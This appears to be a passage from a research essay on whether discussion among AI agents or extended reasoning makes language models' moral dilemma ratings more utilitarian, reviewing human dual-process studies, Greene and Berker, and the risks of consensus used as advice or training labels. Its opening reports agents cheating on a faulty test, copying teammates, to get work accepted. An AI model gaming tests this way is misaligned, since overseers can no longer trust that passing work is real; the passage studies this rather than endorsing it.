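Conformity helped cheating spread, but cheating had the advantage because it was the only way to pass the faulty test. Having honest teammates who failed the test even made cheating slightly more common. However, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

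### Breaking a rule and approving of someone who does

Vaid's agents got their work accepted by breaking a rule that applied to them. A model that gives the doctor's decision a 6 breaks no instruction and gains nothing, since the prompt asks for its opinion of what a fictional character did. Models may also abandon an instruction about software tests much more easily than a rule against killing.

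A model's judgment can change without its behavior changing. It might call a teammate's cheat unacceptable and then copy it, or defend the doctor in a discussion and refuse to help with a real poisoning. Researchers could test whether judgment and behavior are linked by asking agents to rate a teammate's cheat on the seven-point scale before they start their own task. If seeing accepted cheats raised both the ratings and the cheating, the comparison with moral discussions would be much stronger. If the ratings stayed low while agents cheated anyway, the cheating results would do little to explain why moral ratings rise.

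### What could push ratings upward?

Conformity alone would not produce the utilitarian shift. The copies might all lean toward the sacrifice only when they are in a group. Arguments for saving more people might persuade models more than arguments for following the rule. Or the prompt might encourage agents to revise their opinions, which would mostly raise scores that start low.

The lack of an average shift on impersonal dilemmas is weak evidence against the idea that models shift because they are invited to revise their answers. The reported fall in ratings among pairs of different models is evidence against the idea that utilitarian arguments are more persuasive. A utilitarian lean that appears only in groups is compatible with both results, but so far this is little more than a name for the shift, and it would explain the shift only if it predicted something new.

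One experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would choose dilemmas that a model rates about 4 on its own, so that its ratings have equal room to rise and fall. They would write the first message of each discussion themselves, giving a score of 2 in half the discussions and 6 in the other half. Some discussions would contain only scores, while others would include arguments of similar length. They would run every version with and without the invitation to revise.

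| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Conformity alone | An opening 2 lowers later ratings as much as an opening 6 raises them |
| A shared lean in groups | The opening 6 has more influence than the 2, even when agents see only scores |
| More persuasive arguments for the sacrifice | The two openings have equal influence when agents see only scores, but the 6 has more once they see arguments |
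| A prompt that rewards revision | Scores move away from the opening score, up from 2 and down from 6, but much less without the invitation |

More than one of these patterns could appear at once, and the effect sizes would show which mattered most. The researchers should repeat the experiment with personal dilemmas that the model rates 2 or 3 when answering alone, because the original shift occurred in those dilemmas. Testing an impersonal version of each dilemma would show whether the same cause is absent when the harm is indirect.

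## Whether more thought leads to utilitarian verdicts, and whether that is an improvement

Discussion might produce the utilitarian shift simply by making models think longer, if longer thought favors outcomes over rules. Psychologists have tested this idea for more than two decades on people who judge dilemmas alone. If it also holds for single models, the extra reasoning may matter more than the group, and the shift might even be an improvement.

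### Intuition and deliberation in people

Greene's dual-process account is the best-known version of the idea. On this account, the thought of harming somebody triggers a quick emotional reaction that favors deontological verdicts, while utilitarian verdicts come from slower, more effortful weighing of costs and benefits. The footbridge case provokes a strong reaction that few people override, and the switch case provokes a weak one or none.

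If this is right, distracting people should make utilitarian verdicts harder to reach. In a 2008 experiment, Greene and colleagues had people judge dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key whenever a 5 appeared. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the dual-process account, reports that this clearly slowed utilitarian answers. But Gawronski and colleagues list the experiment among those in which distraction did not change the verdicts.

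*Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies with 4,204 people. The studies measured reasoning in several ways, including questionnaires about thinking style, puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and games that reward planning ahead. On average, people who reasoned better, or were more inclined to reason, gave more utilitarian verdicts.

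Several of the studies also included dilemmas in which the harm brings no net benefit. This allowed them to measure concern for outcomes separately from objection to harm, as the CNI model does, though unlike that model they did not separate out a preference for inaction. Better reasoners showed more concern for outcomes, but their objection to harm was neither clearly weaker nor clearly stronger, which counts against the suspicion that they simply mind harm less.

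These results are correlations, as Patil and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't show that thinking harder would change anyone's verdict. Taken together, experiments that try to change how much people think have not shown a clear effect on verdicts. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with a total of 14,003 participants. Researchers had distracted people, tired them out, prompted them to reflect or rely on intuition, or controlled how long they had to answer. The average effect was in the direction Greene's account predicts but was not statistically significant. It was also not significant for personal dilemmas alone, or in the 12 studies that could separate concern for outcomes from objection to harm.

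In a large experiment reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, people gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of dilemmas under time pressure and 45.3% after a delay. The difference was small and non-significant, and it was the opposite of what we would expect if more thought led to utilitarian verdicts. The correlational evidence is also mixed, with three studies in *Bright mind, moral mind?* finding no relationship between intelligence and utilitarian verdicts.

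In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene revises his earlier view and accepts that sacrificial dilemmas probably don't set a fast process against a slow one. He still sees strong evidence, mostly from patients with brain damage, for two distinct processes, one emotional and one more rational.

### What people think about

The content of people's thoughts may matter more than the time they spend thinking. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments in which some participants were asked to think of reasons that would justify their answers and others to go with their gut reaction. In the last experiment, a third group took a moment to think about their intuitions. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms, regardless of how long they took, and had no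 consistent effect on their sensitivity to consequences.

In the first experiment, with 165 participants, the two groups approved of beneficial sacrifices about equally often, so an ordinary sacrificial dilemma would not have revealed the change. It appeared only when the researchers fitted the CNI model to all four versions of each dilemma.

Rokosz and colleagues found that human groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no more sensitive to norms. This is hard to explain if discussion shifts verdicts by making people look for reasons, since having to justify their views to one another might be expected to make group members more sensitive to norms too. Discussion seems to add something other than the search for reasons that people can do alone.

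### The same question in language models

Users can often switch a reasoning model's written reasoning on or off, which in principle allows a cleaner experiment than psychologists can run on people. Some of the evidence, however, comes from comparing different models rather than the same model with reasoning on and off.

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than its non-reasoning model GPT-4o. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated their experiment with two reasoning and two non-reasoning models and varied the prompt. The table shows how often each model endorsed the sacrifice when the prompt described the case in full:

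| Model | Reasoning model? | Switch case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 100% | 71% |
| o3 | Yes | 94% | 43% |

The reasoning models were more utilitarian about pushing the man but not about hitting the switch. This resembles Keshmirian and colleagues' result, in which groups became more utilitarian about direct harm but, on average, not about indirect harm. In the switch case, though, the non-reasoning models were already as utilitarian as they could be. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same ceiling with models from six companies. Every model chose to pull the lever in the classic case, with or without extended reasoning, compared with 73% of the public in an online game.

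Wording can also make as much difference as the choice of model. When Himmelreich asked whether pushing the man was "morally permissible", GPT-4o-mini answered yes 92% of the time. With the original prompt, which asked "Should I?" and named the dilemma without describing it, o3-mini declined to answer 86% of the time. The four models differ in ways other than reasoning, so the table can't show that reasoning causes the difference in their footbridge verdicts.

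*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) makes the cleaner comparison. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judged 100 scenarios with reasoning on and off, except that Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning could only be turned down. The verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are probably noise, because repeated answers in the same mode disagreed on up to 7% of scenarios.

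These percentages count changes in either direction. To get some idea of the direction, Madur had the models name the ethical theory behind each verdict. With reasoning on, DeepSeek called 48% of its answers utilitarian, up from 43%, and GPT-5.5 called 34% of its answers utilitarian, up from 30%. Neither change was significant, and GPT-5.5 also used the deontological label slightly more often. The other three models hardly changed.

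Yes-or-no verdicts would miss most of a shift as small as the one in groups. The models also reasoned at very different lengths, with Claude averaging 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and Qwen 2,639, so Claude's stability is weak evidence about the effect of long reasoning. Even so, these results don't suggest that reasoning alone makes models much more utilitarian.

Other evidence suggests that any effect depends on the case. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that more capable models argue more from outcomes when a dilemma sets a larger group against a smaller one, but more from duties when the groups are the same size. These models seem to be responding to whether the numbers differ, more than becoming utilitarian in general.

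Reasoning can even strengthen the influence of a norm. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests whether models act on their own moral judgments. Each model chose an action after thinking about what was at stake and, in a separate condition, after doing a non-moral task of the same length. Compared with the non-moral task, moral reflection reduced the tendency to choose to violate the norm by roughly 70% in Llama 3.1 and 27% in OLMo-3. Simply naming the norm accounted for about a third of the effect in OLMo-3, although the software usually cut off this model's reasoning before it finished. The tests also measure what a model does rather than how it rates a sacrifice.

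### A debate inside one model

The distinction between one model and a group is also less clear than it seems. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ with that of similar non-reasoning models on 8,262 problems in fields such as logic, math and science. They used another language model to look for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and clashes between views.

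The reasoning models showed more of these signs, even in reasoning of similar length. In a chemistry problem, the judging model identified five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a skeptical one that kept rechecking assumptions. A single model writes all of this text, so the "perspectives" describe how the text reads, not separate participants.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the conversational style helps. When they amplified an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in a smaller model, its accuracy on a number puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. In a separate experiment, models rewarded only for accuracy and correct formatting began to question themselves and change perspective.

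The conversational form of a reasoning model's solo thinking apparently isn't enough to produce the full utilitarian shift, because reasoning models still shift when they join a group. In the six-model study, QwQ gave the highest solo ratings on personal dilemmas, but its ratings rose in groups almost exactly as much as those of Qwen2.5, the non-reasoning model family it comes from. Qwen3, another reasoning model, shifted more than either.

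One reason may be that the two kinds of debate differ in how much the participants disagree. Kim and colleagues found more disagreement in the text of reasoning models, whereas the two agents in the wartime discussion never challenged each other. James Evans, who co-wrote the study, told VentureBeat that debate alone is not enough and that the participants need different views and dispositions. Copies of one model that have to reach consensus do not fit that description well.

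The training also differs. Kim and colleagues rewarded their models for right answers, so habits that exposed mistakes tended to survive. According to Evans, first training models on conversations that ended in wrong answers worked just as well, which suggests that the habit of exploring alternatives mattered most. But those models were still reinforced afterward on problems with a correct answer, and that kind of reward can't show whether a 5 for the doctor's decision is better than a 2.

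### Would a shift caused by reasoning be progress?

Suppose that further experiments did trace the shift to better reasoning. Someone who welcomed it could argue as follows:

1. Deliberation corrects unreliable intuitions.
2. Our intuitions against direct harm are unreliable.
3. So when deliberation makes a verdict on direct harm more utilitarian, the later verdict deserves more trust than the earlier one.

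Some evidence suggests that deliberation can correct a model's judgments. Madur gave the models ten sets of scenarios that differed only in details such as a person's race, religion or age. DeepSeek's verdict varied within three of the ten sets without reasoning, and within only one with reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two inconsistent sets to one, and no model became less consistent. The numbers are tiny, but researchers can measure this kind of improvement without knowing the right verdict. Consistency also improved without any significant move toward utilitarian labels, so a model's moral reasoning can get better without becoming more utilitarian.

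In experiments by Ng and colleagues, reflection made people *more* sensitive to norms, which is a problem for the argument. If verdicts deserve trust because people reached them by reflecting, then deontological verdicts reached that way deserve it too. A defender of the argument would have to explain why weighing costs and benefits counts as correction but finding a reason to respect a rule does not.

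### Greene's defense and Berker's objection

Greene argues against relying on intuitions about direct harm. People judge pushing someone in front of a trolley differently from diverting the trolley with a switch, apparently because pushing involves physical contact. Greene considers contact morally irrelevant, so he concludes that the emotional reaction to pushing is a poor guide to whether it is wrong.

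Greene has also compared moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are our intuitions, which work well in familiar situations, where genes, culture or experience have had a chance to shape them. He argues that in unfamiliar situations we should rely more on deliberate reasoning. This second argument doesn't depend on the footbridge case, but it applies only where our intuitions have had no useful training. The prohibition on killing people at close range is familiar, even though runaway trolleys are not.

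An experiment in *Moral preference reversals* gives Greene some support. People who judged cases separately rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one indirectly to save a few. When people saw the two cases side by side, they rated the direct killing as better. An intuition that reverses with the presentation looks unreliable. But a side-by-side comparison also makes the number of lives saved much easier to notice, so the reversal doesn't by itself show which judgment is mistaken.

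The philosopher Selim Berker replied to Greene in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). Berker's main objection is that Greene's argument doesn't depend on the psychology. It depends on the claim that physical contact is morally irrelevant, which brain scans and reaction times can't establish. We have to decide this by thinking about cases, which means relying on moral intuitions again. If contact is irrelevant, we can discount it without knowing which mental process responds to it. But if some related feature does matter, such as using the stranger's body as a means to stop the trolley, the reaction against pushing him may be a response to something that a simple count of lives leaves out.

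I find this objection a convincing reply to the claim that deontological verdicts are suspect because of the process behind them. The verdicts could still be wrong for ordinary moral reasons.

Greene's argument also needs more support before it applies to language models. A model lacks the alarm response that humans evolved long ago, so its reluctance to approve of the push presumably comes from human writing and from training to avoid harmful answers. That training could be too cautious, or could reflect considered judgments about what an AI system should endorse. Either way, facts about human emotion can't show that the model's first answer is the unreliable one.

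### Accepting harm without caring more about everyone

A reliable process for accepting sacrifices wouldn't make someone a better utilitarian if it left out concern for everyone's welfare. In 2015, Kahane and colleagues found that people who approved of more sacrifices were more inclined toward egoism, gave less to charity and identified less with humanity. In further studies, approval of sacrifices was unrelated to typical utilitarian views about helping distant people in need.

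Patil and colleagues argue that some people who give utilitarian verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas care about the greater good, while others are indifferent to harm. When researchers measure concern for outcomes and indifference to harm separately, antisocial traits correlate with the indifference. But Patil's team did not measure impartial beneficence directly, so their results don't show that good reasoners give strangers' interests more weight than other people do.

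The same question is open for groups of models, because Keshmirian and colleagues' results on the Oxford scale contradict one another. If discussion made models accept more harm without making them more impartial, even a committed utilitarian would have little reason to welcome the change. It would also be hard to attribute the change to deliberation if most discussions resembled the wartime one, where the scores rose while the arguments stayed much the same.

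### A consensus used as advice

Suppose a hospital ethics committee asks three AI agents about the doctor's case, and after a discussion all three rate the poisoning 5. The committee may see three opinions that agree. If the agents are copies of one model, their ratings are closer to a single opinion, which the discussion may have changed. The average shift is small enough that it would rarely turn a rejection into an endorsement, but this can happen, as in the wartime discussion, where the rating went from 2 to 6.

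Single models already show too little doubt in hard cases. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a study led by Hadi Hosseini at Penn State in which models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. People often flipped a coin when given the option, but the models almost never did. The models also tended to focus on a single trait, such as a patient's drinking, while people weighed several. If a group of such models agreed unanimously, the difficulty of the choice would be even harder to see.

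Himmelreich worries about a "utilitarian default", in which models recommend the utilitarian option to many people, mostly regardless of the details of the case. Advice can also change for reasons unrelated to the case. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever 30% of the time on one day and 14% nine days later, with the same prompt and model version.

A committee would learn more from the agents' separate first ratings, the strongest argument against the final verdict, and a second run with the question reworded. If the first ratings were 2, 2 and 3 and the consensus was 5, the committee should ask what argument justified the change.

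### A consensus used as a training label

Using consensus to train models could have longer-lasting effects. Developers can reward a model for matching the known answer to a math problem, but without an answer key for moral dilemmas, they might treat the answer that several copies agree on as correct and train the next version to give it.

If copies of a model vote separately, taking the majority verdict strengthens whatever the model already leans toward. A majority vote of three turns 60% approval of an act into about 65%. If the developer trains the next version to approve at that rate and repeats the process, approval rises to about 72% and then 80%. A model that starts at 40% falls to about 35%, 28% and 20% over the same three rounds. The model becomes more consistent, but the process adds no new moral considerations.

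Training the model on labels from discussion could move it away from its original lean. Suppose it rates direct harms 2.9 alone and 3.15 in groups. After training on the group ratings, the new version would give 3.15 alone. If groups of each new version added another quarter of a point, the fifth version trained this way would pass the neutral point of 4. The shift might well shrink or stop before then. But a developer who compared each version only with its own groups would see a small shift every time and could miss how far the solo ratings had moved.

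Using different models would remove only some of the shared bias. Madur points out that classic dilemmas almost certainly appear in every model's training data, so agreement on them may reflect a memorized textbook answer. On the 21 scenarios where the five models were not unanimous at first, an average of only 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models gave the same verdict. A three-to-two split gives 4 matching pairs and a four-to-one split gives 6, so about 15 of these cases had a single dissenting model and about 6 were split three to two. Turning on reasoning raised the average to 6.7, but that increase would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Unanimous labels would therefore be available mainly for cases where they are least needed, and a majority label would hide the dissent in the others.

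A developer who still wanted to use them could train the model to reflect the full spread of solo ratings instead of a single agreed score. The developer should also test each new version on harm that does no good, such as poisoning a patient to prevent a mild cold. If the model's approval of such harm rises too, it has not simply learned to weigh outcomes better.
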